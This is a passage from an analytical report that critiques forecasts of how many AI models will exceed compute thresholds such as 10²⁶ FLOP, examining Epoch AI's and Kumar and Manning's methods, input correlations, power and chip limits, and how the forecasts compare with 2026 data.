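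At first, the forecast is highly sensitive to the number of models near the largest run, because 10²⁶ FLOP is at the frontier in 2025 and an extra model near the frontier is usually an extra model above the threshold. By 2030 this input is relatively unimportant, even though its range has grown to a factor of 19. The median inputs for 2030 imply a largest run of a few times 10²⁹ FLOP. A model with a tenth of that compute is still hundreds of times above the threshold, so moving more models into the group near the largest run mostly adds ones that would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP anyway.

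The total number of models becomes more important over the same period. If the number near the frontier stays fixed, any additional models are smaller. Most of these use less than 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, but by 2030 the average notable model uses about that much, so many of them pass the threshold.

The distribution of compute and the total number of models have the most consistent influence, and investment has a smaller but still significant one. Investment can matter less than the total even though its range is much wider, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of the models published in 2030 pass 10²⁶ FLOP, and the logarithm of their compute follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude. Cutting investment from $200 billion to $30 billion divides every model's compute by 6.7, but the share that passes falls only from 50% to 29%. Over the full range of investment,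 from $30 billion to $1 trillion, the year's count changes by a factor of 2.3, while moving the total from 68 to 310 models can change it by a factor of up to 4.6.

This ranking applies to one threshold. The first model above 10²⁸ FLOP appears in 2027 in the aggressive scenario, 2028 in the median and 2029 in the conservative. Investment and the number of models near the frontier would probably rank higher in a test at that threshold, because 10²⁸ stays close to the largest training run for longer.

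### Why hardware and training time seemed unimportant

Investment, price-performance and training time multiply together, so all three have an elasticity of 1 and their effects can differ only if their ranges do. Epoch AI gives the same explanation, noting that its uncertainty about hardware and training time spans a factor of 3 to 10, compared with about 300 for investment in 2030.

The figure of 300 doesn't match the published scenarios, in which investment varies by a factor of 33. It may come from an earlier draft, but even with the $2 trillion that Epoch AI first used for the aggressive scenario, the low value would have to be about $7 billion to give a factor of 300. In the published scenarios, investment still has the widest range of the three, at 1.5 orders of magnitude compared with 0.5 to 1 for the others, but its lead is much smaller than the explanation implies.

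The range for hardware also depends on a choice about correlation, because price-performance combines several uncertain quantities. Epoch AI gives these ranges:

| Component of price-performance | Range | Factor by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed of an H100 in training | 0.99 to 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 2.0 |
| Utilization rate | 20–60% | 3.0 |
| Cost per H100, with server and networking | $24,000 to $48,000 | 2.0 |
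| Yearly growth in chip performance | 1.3 to 1.6 times | 3.9 |
| Yearly growth in chip price | 1.0 to 1.2 times | 3.3 |

If these five ranges are 80% intervals for independent inputs, they combine to a factor of about 10, in line with the top of Epoch AI's range. Setting all five inputs to their extremes at once gives a factor of about 150. Some of the inputs are clearly related. The higher peak speed assumes 8-bit numbers, and the same starting point could represent 16-bit training at 50% utilization or 8-bit training at 25%. Pairing high speed with low utilization narrows the combined range, but other pairings could widen it.

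Epoch AI used the sensitivity results to help decide which inputs to vary between scenarios. It left out price-performance and training time because they had little effect. It also left out the distribution of compute, which had more effect than investment, because investment is easier to define and interpret as a single value. This makes the scenarios easier to discuss, since a reader can form a view on whether anyone will build a $200 billion cluster but probably has no view on how compute is distributed. However, the range of 61 to 528 models doesn't reflect uncertainty about that distribution, which is one of the most influential inputs.

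### The power check

The scenarios specify only the cost of the largest training run. To estimate what all the runs would require, Epoch AI added up the FLOP of every model projected for a year. It then calculated how many of the best available chips, running all year, would be needed to perform that many operations, and multiplied that number by the power and cost of each chip. In the median scenario, all the models together use about five times as much compute as the largest one.

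The preliminary scenarios failed this check because both implied unreasonably high power demand. They assumed that the largest run of 2030 would use $300 billion of hardware in the median case and $2 trillion in the aggressive case. Epoch AI cut these figures to $200 billion and $1 trillion. The revised scenarios imply that training will need about 50 gigawatts in 2030 in the median case and 700 in the aggressive case, while projections for all AI use worldwide centre on about 100 gigawatts. Because every model's compute scales with the largest run, the preliminary scenarios would have implied roughly 75 and 1,400 gigawatts if nothing else changed.

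The one-at-a-time analysis had not revealed the problem, partly because it measured the number of models, not their power use. In the bell-curve example, raising investment from $200 billion to $300 billion increases the share of models above 10²⁶ FLOP only from 50% to about 55% but raises power demand by half.

Testing one input at a time could also have made power demand look acceptable. The median scenario needs 50 gigawatts and the aggressive scenario needs 700, which is 14 times as much. Raising investment alone to $1 trillion multiplies the median figure by 5, to 250 gigawatts. The higher model numbers must account for the remaining factor of 2.8, which on its own would raise demand to 140 gigawatts. Both results are within the range of 45 to 327 gigawatts that Epoch AI cites from RAND, a US research organisation, for global AI demand in 2030, but the two changes together exceed it.

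It is debatable whether the revised aggressive scenario passes the check. It fits only RAND's highest estimate, which Epoch AI elsewhere puts at around 700 gigawatts, and only if training takes almost all the power, leaving little for research or for running finished models. The hardware would cost up to $13 trillion, nearly half of US GDP. Epoch AI calls this plausible but unlikely.

The correction also slowed the median scenario, which Epoch AI describes as a continuation of past trends, with investment growing about threefold a year from $3 billion at the start of 2025. At that rate, investment would pass $200 billion in less than four years. Reaching $200 billion only in 2030 implies growth of about 2.3-fold a year or less. Epoch AI could have lowered the number of models instead, which would have reduced the forecast count more directly.

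### Links between inputs that the model leaves out

Epoch AI says that it does not model "interactions" between investment, price-performance and training time. Its examples are what this report calls correlations. High investment might pay for better hardware, and if hardware improves faster, older chips become less attractive sooner and developers might shorten their training runs.

*The longest training run*, an earlier analysis, explains why training time depends on the other inputs. It assumes that a developer has a fixed deadline and chooses when to start training. Starting later gives the developer better hardware and a larger budget, but less time to train. Epoch AI later estimated that longer runs had accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that this source of growth could end around 2027. Developers might respond by using more chips, which would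 be another reason for short runs and high investment to occur together.

The two correlations have opposite effects on the forecast. The ranges for 2030 span a factor of 33 for investment, 10 for price-performance and 2.7 for training time (100 days to nine months). As a rough illustration, suppose these are 80% intervals.

| Assumed correlations with log investment | Largest run: top of 80% interval ÷ bottom |
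|---|---|
| None | 75 |
| Price-performance +0.5 | 175 |
| Training time −0.5 | 49 |
| Both | 123 |

The widening effect is stronger because price-performance is much more uncertain than training time. The effect on the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP would be smaller, because that number depends only weakly on the size of the largest run.

Besides omitting these links, the published 80% intervals omit uncertainty about investment and both model numbers, because each scenario fixes those three inputs. The intervals do reflect uncertainty about price-performance, training time and the distribution of compute. The interval around 235 is therefore conditional on the median scenario being right about the three fixed inputs, and the chance that the true count falls inside it is probably well below 80%. Epoch AI also excludes wars, natural disasters and any effect of regulation on the number of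 models.

The count probably misses many smaller models. In 2025, at least 324 models had probably passed 10²³ FLOP, but only 84 of them were notable and had a specific compute estimate. For thresholds two or three orders of magnitude below the frontier, Epoch AI warns that the true total could be four or more times its projection. In the median scenario, 10²⁶ FLOP will be that far below the frontier by 2030, so a regulator could face many more than 235 models.

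### The back-test

Epoch AI tested its method by using data up to 2022 to predict how many new models would pass each of four high compute thresholds in 2024. The predictions were off by 5 models on average. With data only up to 2019, before large language models became prominent, the average error was 8.5. Epoch AI considers these results fairly good, but an error of 5 is large relative to the count at thresholds that only a handful of models have passed.

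The test also extended the past trend in training compute directly, rather than rebuilding it from investment, price-performance and training time as the model does. It therefore provides some support for the way the method turns a compute trend into a number of models, but little evidence about the investment scenarios. Both predictions were also for the same year, so they provide only one outcome to learn from.

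### How the forecast compares with 2026

The median forecast was about 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. The forecast for the start of 2027 was about 10 models in the conservative scenario and about 80 in the aggressive one.

Far fewer models have a published estimate that high. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Only Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶, were above 10²⁶. In September 2026 the largest run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶. If compute had kept growing 4.6-fold a year from Grok-3, the largest run would have passed 2 × 10²⁷ by early 2026.

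Estimates on the forum LessWrong are higher. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* suggests that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 may each have used 10 to 25 times as much compute as GPT-4, or about 2 to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts the largest models of 2026 at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and names Mythos 5 as the probable example and GPT-5.5 as a possible one. Including these models brings the count to six or seven.

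The count is closer to the conservative scenario than to the median, but it is too uncertain to rule out either. Developers disclose little about their largest runs, and 8 of the 33 models on the 2025 list have no numerical compute estimate. Figures marked "speculative" in Epoch AI's *AI Models* database may be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction.

A lack of money or power does not explain a shortfall. According to Epoch AI, the largest known data centre in September 2026 had cost $35 billion. That is already more than the conservative scenario's $30 billion for 2030, though the $35 billion may include buildings as well as hardware. The power check had put demand from all notable training runs in 2026 at 1 gigawatt in the median scenario. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* shows that OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts for all purposes at the end of 2025.

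Part of the explanation is how companies used their chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 in pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. The company also needed those chips for experiments and for serving customers, and it could improve its models more cheaply by training them to reason. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, compute for reasoning training grows about tenfold every three to five months, far faster than pretraining compute. The 2025 forecast has no separate input for how a company divides its chips among these uses, so its sensitivity analysis could not test how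 much the count depends on that decision.

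## Kumar and Manning's forecast of frontier model counts

Kumar and Manning include an input for how the industry divides its chips, which Epoch AI's forecast lacks. They estimate all the compute that AI uses in a year, take the share that goes to training, and divide that share among models of different sizes. Epoch AI instead started with the largest training run and worked down to the smaller ones.

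Kumar and Manning expect 165 models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. Their median for models above 10²⁶ FLOP is 81. Epoch AI's median scenario reaches 80 such models about a year earlier.

### From total compute to a number of models

The forecast has four main inputs:

1. Total AI compute, which grows about 4.1-fold a year. This figure combines two estimates, one of which, 3.4-fold growth, comes from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*.
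2. The share of total compute that developers use for training, which starts at 40% and falls.
3. The allocation gradient, k, which sets how training compute divides between large and small models.
4. The largest model share (LMS), which is the fraction of a year's training compute that goes to the largest model.

Let T be the year's training compute and M the compute of the largest model, so that M = LMS × T. Models no larger than m together receive a fraction (m ÷ M)ᵏ of the training compute. In the baseline, k is close to 1, so this fraction is about m ÷ M. Models less than a tenth the size of the largest therefore get about 10% of the compute, and larger models get the rest.

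With k at 1, models in a narrow range of sizes from m to m + dm receive T × dm ÷ M of compute. Dividing by m gives the number of models in that range. Adding up all the ranges from the threshold to M gives the year's count:

models above the threshold = ln(M ÷ threshold) ÷ LMS

Every size class, meaning a range of sizes that spans a factor of ten, therefore contains the same number of models, 2.3 ÷ LMS.

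A simplified version of the forecast makes these relationships easier to follow. It fixes k at 1 and LMS at 0.15. The largest run uses 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, and training compute grows 3.5-fold a year rather than 4.1-fold because the training share falls. With these settings, which are not Kumar and Manning's own, the simplified version gives 164 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶, close to both published medians.

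| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | New models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 6 | 6 |
| 2024 | 9.1 × 10²⁵ | 15 | 21 |
| 2025 | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 23 | 44 |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 31 | 76 |
| 2027 | 3.9 × 10²⁷ | 40 | 116 |
| 2028 | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 48 | 164 |

Compute grows exponentially, but the number of new models per year rises by only about eight annually because the formula takes the logarithm of compute. Multiplying compute by 3.5 always adds ln(3.5) ÷ 0.15 models to the yearly count. The total therefore grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially, as Kumar and Manning find.

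### Why the largest model's share matters so much

In Kumar and Manning's example, each size class contains about 56 models if LMS is 0.05 and about 5 if it is 0.5. The example's average model sizes contain an exponent error, but the counts can be recomputed. If training compute totals 100 units and LMS is 0.05, the largest model uses 5 units and the top size class runs from 0.5 to 5, with a logarithmic midpoint of 1.58. That class gets 90 units, enough for 57 models. With an LMS of 0.5, the midpoint is 15.8 units, so the same 90 units are enough for 5.7 models. The exact formula gives 46 and 4.6, because the average model in a class is somewhat larger than the logarithmic midpoint. Under both calculations, raising LMS tenfold reduces the count to a tenth, because the same compute trains fewer models when each one is larger.

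The effect is a little weaker at a fixed threshold, because a lower LMS also brings the largest run closer to the threshold. In the simplified version, halving LMS from 2025 onwards raises the 2028 total from 164 to 269, and doubling it lowers the total to 102. Doubling training compute in the same years adds only 18 models.

Halving LMS also adds more models when LMS is already low. Moving it from 0.5 to 0.25 adds 41 models, while moving it from 0.1 to 0.05 adds 142. Kumar and Manning extended their LMS range downwards partly because low values affect the output strongly, although it is debatable whether an input's influence is a reason to widen its range.

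Some proposed rules would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, instead of using a fixed FLOP threshold. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that such a rule would cover 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. The median stays steady because growth in compute cancels out of the formula, leaving a count of 2.3 ÷ LMS. A count of 14 to 16 corresponds to an LMS of 0.14 to 0.16. The count is still uncertain, since it would be 46 if LMS were 0.05 and about 5 if it were 0.5.

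Other evidence gives a similar LMS. In Epoch AI's median scenario, total training compute is about five times that of the largest run, which implies an LMS of 0.2. LMS could have been higher in early 2025. Grok-3 used 56% of the compute among models released in the first half of that year that Epoch AI estimates used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The true share was lower, because several large models have no estimate and the calculation excludes all models below the threshold.

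### The appendix tests

In the appendices, Kumar and Manning change one assumption at a time and rerun the forecast. GATE, in the third row of the table, is Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation.

| Assumption changed | Median models above 10²⁵ FLOP by end of 2028 | Change from 165 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling of LMS | 137 | −17% |
| Equal weight on the two growth estimates | 195 | +18% |
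| Training shares from GATE | 221 | +34% |
| k between 0.5 and 0.7 | 359 | +118% |

(Two of the appendix tables are identical, and one of them is probably a copying error.)

Each row replaces a baseline assumption with a single alternative, so the results lack the low and high cases for each input that a proper tornado chart needs. Switching to uniform sampling, for instance, shows little about how far LMS itself could move the forecast. It lowers the count because more of the draws have high values. If the range ran from 0.05 to 0.5, half of the draws would be above 0.275, compared with 0.16 if sampling were uniform on a logarithmic scale.

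The result for k deserves the most attention, because 359 is well above the top of the 90% interval. The interval allows for uncertainty within the baseline assumptions, and one of those is that k is close to 1. For other values of k, the yearly count is:

k ÷ ((1 − k) × LMS) × [(M ÷ threshold)¹⁻ᵏ − 1]

With k at 0.6, each size class has 2.5 times as many models as the class above it. The simplified version then gives 374 models, close to the published 359. Most of the increase comes late, with 170 new models in 2028 instead of 48, because the largest run by then is about 1,000 times the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. At the 10²⁶ threshold, the same change raises the total by only 44%, from 81 to 117.

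A value of k below 1 is plausible. Databases tend to miss small models, as Epoch AI's list of notable models does, which makes compute look more concentrated in large models than it is. A gradient fitted to such data would be too high, and the forecast would be too low for thresholds far behind the frontier.

The tests also cannot show how the effect of compute depends on k. Doubling training compute from 2025 onwards adds 18 models when k is 1 but 126 when k is 0.6. A forecaster who tested compute growth with k fixed at 1 would conclude that compute growth hardly mattered.

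### Growth and the training share

Later data suggest that growth of 4.1-fold a year is somewhat high for the world as a whole. According to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Reducing growth in the same proportion from 2025 removes about 14 models from the simplified total for 2028. The true effect may be larger, because the simplified version probably understates the influence of training compute. In that version, raising the share of compute used for training from 40% to 100%, the largest possible increase at 2.5-fold, adds 24 models. The published test with GATE's shares adds 56. Part of the gap, but probably not all of it, arises because the baseline share falls over time.

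The training share is hard to estimate because much of what companies call training never produces a model that counts towards a threshold. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the runs that produced released models took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its rival MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI also spent about $1.8 billion on running its models in 2024, on top of $5 billion for research and development. Final runs were therefore about 7% of its total compute spending. Their share of FLOP was probably higher, since experiments use chips less efficiently.

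Lowering the assumed training share from 40% to 7% would remove about 46 models from the simplified forecast if nothing else changed. But the past number of models is partly known, and the simplified version gives 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the middle of 2025, the same number that Epoch AI found. A forecaster who cut the training share that far would have to raise total compute or lower LMS to keep matching that count. Past model counts constrain the product of total compute and training share better than either input alone. Errors in the two should therefore be negatively correlated, and drawing them independently exaggerates the uncertainty about their product. Past counts don't constrain the future change in the training share in this way.

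### Which inputs should move together

As Kumar and Manning describe their simulation, it draws the inputs separately. There are good reasons to expect some of them to move together.

LMS is roughly the largest developer's share of all training compute multiplied by the fraction of its training compute that it puts into one model. The midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for cluster size, duration and rental price imply that GPT-4.5 cost about $390 million to train, or roughly 80% of what OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024. If five developers of equal size did all the training and each put 80% of its training compute into one model, LMS would be 0.16.

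Suppose many new buyers start training large models. Their orders would raise total compute and reduce the largest developer's share of it, so LMS would likely fall too. Higher total compute and a lower LMS both raise the model count. The new buyers would probably train mostly smaller models, which would lower k and raise the count further. The next table shows the effect in the simplified version, with each change starting in 2025.

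| Change | Added models by end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| Training compute doubles | 18 |
| LMS falls from 0.15 to 0.10 | 55 |
| k falls from 1 to 0.8 | 74 |
| All three | 211 |

The effects of the three changes, each made on its own, add up to 147 models. The other 64 come from interaction between the inputs, and correlation between the inputs makes the three changes more likely to occur together.

Total training compute and LMS are enough to estimate the likely effect of correlation on the published interval. In the simplified version, a 1% rise in training compute raises the count by 0.16%, and a 1% fall in LMS raises it by 0.7%. This estimate assumes that the 90% range for training compute extends a factor of three either way, and that the range for LMS is just wide enough to match the width of the published interval when the two inputs are independent. A correlation of −0.6 between them widens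 the interval from 103–306 to about 94–336. If compute affects the count twice as strongly as the simplified version implies, the interval becomes 89–352. The median hardly changes. Including k would widen the interval further, mainly at the top.

The correlation could also be positive. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's grew about threefold, and argues that OpenAI and Anthropic may take a much larger share within a few years. If leading companies drive the growth in total compute and train the largest models, compute and LMS rise together, and their effects on the model count partly cancel out. A correlation of +0.6 would narrow the interval to about 115–273.

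Company shares are only a loose guide to LMS, however. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 xAI (now SpaceXAI) had the least compute of five leading developers, about 615,000 H100e compared with OpenAI's 1.74 million. Yet xAI had trained Grok 4, the largest model with a known estimate. A forecaster in April 2025 could not tell whether growth would come from new buyers or from the leaders, so the sign of the correlation was uncertain. That uncertainty is a reason to run the forecast with both signs, not to assume a correlation of zero.

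The results also depend on how often a simulation redraws each input. In their own simulation, Denain and Wu drew one utilization rate and one rental price and applied them to every model, because they regarded both as conditions of the market or the period. If they had drawn new values for each model, high and low errors would have offset each other and the total would have looked more certain. In the simplified version, drawing a new LMS every year cuts its contribution to the standard deviation of the 2028 total by about half, compared with one draw for all four years. An unusually low LMS one year probably makes a low value more likely the next, because the structure of the industry changes slowly.

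### The retrodiction for 2020–2023

Kumar and Manning also checked their method by retrodiction, using the model to estimate counts for 2020 to 2023 and comparing them with the recorded counts. This is a useful test of the step from training compute to a number of models. If using k and LMS to divide compute among models gave counts that were wrong by a factor of ten, the comparison would probably have revealed the error.

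Testing the model against only four past yearly counts gives little evidence about whether its 90% interval for 2028 is wide enough. If the years were independent, a method whose intervals contain the truth 90% of the time would have a 66% chance of capturing all four counts, and one whose intervals contain it only 70% of the time would have a 24% chance. Capturing all four would therefore favour the better method by less than three to one. The evidence is weaker still because neighbouring years share the same trends and because the outcomes were public before Kumar and Manning built the model.

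The years 2020–2023 also differ from the forecast period. Only a handful of models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2023, all close to the frontier. By 2028, most models above that threshold will be far behind the frontier, where the result depends heavily on k. A comparable test for 2020–2023 would use thresholds around a thousandth of the largest training run, but records of models that small are incomplete. Even recent counts at 10²⁵ FLOP are uncertain. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had 33 models, and Epoch named another 22 that it thought were below the threshold but could not rule out.

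The retrodiction also does not test what happens when developers change how they use compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI increased training compute about 100-fold with each numbered generation of GPT until GPT-5, which broke that pattern in 2025. Because the retrodiction ends in 2023 and contains no such break, it cannot show whether the ranges for LMS and the training share are wide enough to cover one.

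## Forecasts set by the scarcest input

Epoch AI's forecast of model counts used electricity only to check its totals. An earlier Epoch AI study, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), treated electricity as one of four limits on the largest training run, along with chips, training data and latency (delays that more chips cannot remove). The largest runs then used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Six more years of that growth would bring the largest run to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

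The study estimated how large a training run each limit would allow in 2030 if it were the only one. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power would be the first limit reached, followed by chips. It did not predict whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars such a run would cost.

### Four limits on the largest training run

| Limit | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP, 80% range) |
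|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100e | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

The power estimate starts with all US data centres, which had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts. Growth of 15% a year would bring that to about 90 gigawatts by 2030. Other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. The best-supplied developer might control a third of this and put 80% of its share into one run, which comes to about 8 gigawatts. Because AI gets only what other uses leave, the result is very sensitive to total growth. Growth of 10% a year would leave only about 11 gigawatts for AI, while 20% would leave 59.

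Epoch AI expected chip production to grow by 30–100% a year, in line with advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. In the median case, one training run could use the equivalent of 100 million H100 GPUs, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The data limit has the widest range, partly because the training compute it allows grows with the square of the amount of data. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule is to use 20 tokens per parameter (an adjustable number in the model), and training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. A dataset of D tokens therefore supports a run of 6 × (D ÷ 20) × D, or 0.3D² FLOP, so a 50-fold range in tokens becomes a range of roughly 3,000-fold in FLOP.

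Latency matters because training is partly sequential. Data is processed in batches, and each batch must finish before the next starts. Within each batch, the model's layers also run one after another. Larger batches reduce the number of batches needed, but beyond a certain size the further reduction is small. A training run of fixed duration therefore has a maximum size, however many chips the developer owns.

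### Testing a minimum one input at a time

A small example shows what happens to one-at-a-time analysis when the scarcest input sets the result. Suppose a developer has enough chips for 100 units of compute, enough money for 110 and enough power for 160. It can get only 100 units, so chips are the binding constraint. Money and power are slack, meaning the developer has more of them than it can use.

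| Change | Chips | Money | Power | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 110 | 160 | 100 |
| Double chips | 200 | 110 | 160 | 110 |
| Double money | 100 | 220 | 160 | 100 |
| Double power | 100 | 110 | 320 | 100 |
| Double chips and money | 200 | 220 | 160 | 160 |
| Halve chips | 50 | 110 | 160 | 50 |
| Halve money | 100 | 55 | 160 | 55 |
| Halve power | 100 | 110 | 80 | 80 |
| Halve chips and money | 50 | 55 | 160 | 50 |

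Doubling each of the three inputs separately adds a total of 10 units. Doubling chips and money together adds 60, and doubling all three adds 100. Doubling money adds nothing on its own, but it adds 50 units once chips have been doubled.

Adding the separate effects understates gains but overstates losses. Halving chips, money and power separately removes 50, 45 and 20 units. These losses add up to 115, more than the developer had to begin with. Halving all three at once removes only 50, the same as halving chips alone.

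In a tornado chart, the bar for chips would run from 50 to 110, the bar for money from 55 to 100, and the bar for power from 80 to 100. The central forecast of 100 is at or near the top of every bar. Varying power by 20% in either direction doesn't change the forecast, so a narrower test could leave power off the chart.

The binding constraint can also differ between countries in the same model. Hazy Research's *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025) limits each country's compute to the minimum of what its power and its chips can support. It argues that export controls leave China short of advanced chips while it can keep adding power plants, and that the United States has the opposite problem. In that model, varying China's power supply alone would not change its compute, and varying the chip supply alone would not change American compute.

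The more slack an input has, the later its growth rate starts to matter. A simulator for a Stanford course lists chip production growing 45% a year and energy capacity 15%, and sets the growth of usable compute at 15%, the lowest rate on its list. That is right only if energy is already the limit. In the example above, with chips at 100 and power at 160, compute would grow 45% a year for about two years if money were not a constraint, then slow to 15% once power became the limit.

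### How the study combined its limits

Epoch AI's model contains several minimums and one maximum. A developer that spreads a training run over many sites needs both power and fast connections between them, so the model takes the smaller of those two limits. The developer could instead use a single campus of 1 to 5 gigawatts, which would allow 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The model takes the larger of the two results, since the developer can choose either arrangement. The study gives no formula for the last step, the joint minimum of power, chips, data and latency. Its conclusion of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP matches the geometric mean of the range for power, the lowest of the four limits. It also matches the point that the past trend would reach.

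The four limits share some assumptions. Epoch AI assumed that the largest run would last two to nine months and that one developer could obtain 10–40% of the available power or chips. (An appendix gives 16–40%, with a central value of 26%.) If that share were 10% instead of 26%, the power and chip limits would both fall by a factor of 2.6. If the two ranges are 80% intervals, these shared assumptions alone give the logarithms of the power and chip limits a correlation of about 0.2.

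In the study's equations, the latency limit also depends on run length, with an elasticity of about 1.6 if batch size is fixed, compared with 1 for the power and chip limits. Lengthening a run from two months to nine therefore raises the power and chip limits 4.5-fold and the latency limit about 11-fold. The data limit does not depend on run length.

Epoch AI estimated that a US national project could bring a training run on the scale expected for 2030 forward to the end of 2027, mainly by putting the country's chips under one organization. A one-at-a-time test that raised chip supply but not the developer's share of power would miss much of that effect whenever power was the scarcer input.

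Epoch AI's simulation also included a correlation of 0.5 between growth in US data-centre power and growth in chip production, reasoning that heavy investment in chips would bring investment in power. Epoch AI used the same correlation between run length and each of those growth rates, explaining that developers would train for longer if power or chips were scarce. But scarcity means slow growth, so that explanation points to a negative correlation.

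The sign of the correlation between power and duration considerably affects the width of the interval for the run's size. As a rough illustration, suppose that 2 to 45 gigawatts and two to nine months are 80% intervals, and that the run's size is proportional to power times duration. With no correlation, the top of the 80% interval for the run's size is 32 times the bottom. A correlation of +0.5 raises that ratio to 59, and −0.5 lowers it to 15.

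### Why correlation moves the centre of the forecast

In the product models of the earlier sections, correlation between the logarithms of the inputs changed the width of a forecast but not its median. When the forecast is the smallest of several limits, correlation also changes the median. If four limits are independent and have the same median, the forecast exceeds that median only when all four limits do, which has a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If the limits are perfectly correlated, they all exceed it or fall short together, so the probability is 50%.

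The next table adds an intermediate case. Each limit follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude.

| Correlation between every pair | Chance that all four exceed the common median | Median of the minimum ÷ common median | Standard deviation of the minimum (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

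A forecaster who wrongly assumes that the four limits are independent gets a central forecast that is too low and a range that is too narrow. The forecaster counts four separate chances for something to be scarce, but there is in effect only one when a shared cause, such as weak investment, lies behind all four limits.

The ranges published in Epoch AI's study allow a similar calculation. Fitting a bell curve on a logarithmic scale to each 80% range gives a 50% chance that power would allow a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 80% for chips, 82% for data and nearly 100% for latency. If the limits were independent, the chance that all four would allow such a run would be 32%, and the median of the lowest limit would be about 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A correlation of 0.5 between power and chips raises the chance to 37%. Perfect correlation among all four raises it to 50% and the median to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

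The study's headline estimate is therefore closer to the middle of its tightest limit than to the middle of the joint minimum. The study still called the run likely to be feasible. That may be reasonable, because it chose conservative estimates. For instance, it assumed that power supply would not exceed the forecasts of utilities and independent analysts, even though building extra power stations would add only about 40% to the cost of the chips.

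### What changed after 2024

Power supply has grown faster than the study expected. The study's central forecast was 30 gigawatts of US capacity for AI by 2030, up from about 3 gigawatts in North America at the end of 2023. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts worldwide AI capacity at about 30 gigawatts in the last quarter of 2025. If half of that was in the United States, the country had reached half the capacity forecast for 2030 within two years. Some of the apparent growth may come from better data, since in August 2025 Epoch AI had put US capacity at only 5 gigawatts.

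Chip efficiency has also grown faster than the study assumed. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten. These rates imply that computing power per watt grew about 43% a year, compared with the 28% the study assumed. Over six years, annual growth of 40% instead of 28% would allow 1.7 times as much compute from the same electricity.

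In August 2025, Epoch AI forecast that the largest training run of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, without modelling whether anyone could supply that much power. It expected run lengths to grow only 10–20% a year, down from 26–50%, because developers want to use new methods quickly. Shorter runs could lead developers to build larger clusters to reach the same compute, or they could slow the growth of compute. Varying run length alone requires assuming one of these responses. By December 2025, Epoch AI was arguing that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. It had also described how a 10-gigawatt run could work across a dozen sites, though it expected developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses first.

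Chip supply has grown quickly as well. The study calculated that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take almost 20 million H100e. If one developer could obtain a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million. According to Epoch AI, chipmakers had delivered roughly 15 million by late 2025. If the stock grows 2.3-fold a year, it will pass 100 million in early 2028. Epoch AI also reports that Broadcom alone shipped Google chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, as many as the study's highest projection for H100 shipments in all of 2024.

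Chips were nevertheless scarce during the memory shortage of 2026, because demand grew even faster. For much of that year, chips probably constrained many developers more than power did, whereas the study expected power to be the tighter constraint in 2030. The order could change again, because a successful expansion of chip production would use up the spare power.

China's position fits Hazy Research's account more clearly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a November 2026 estimate that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

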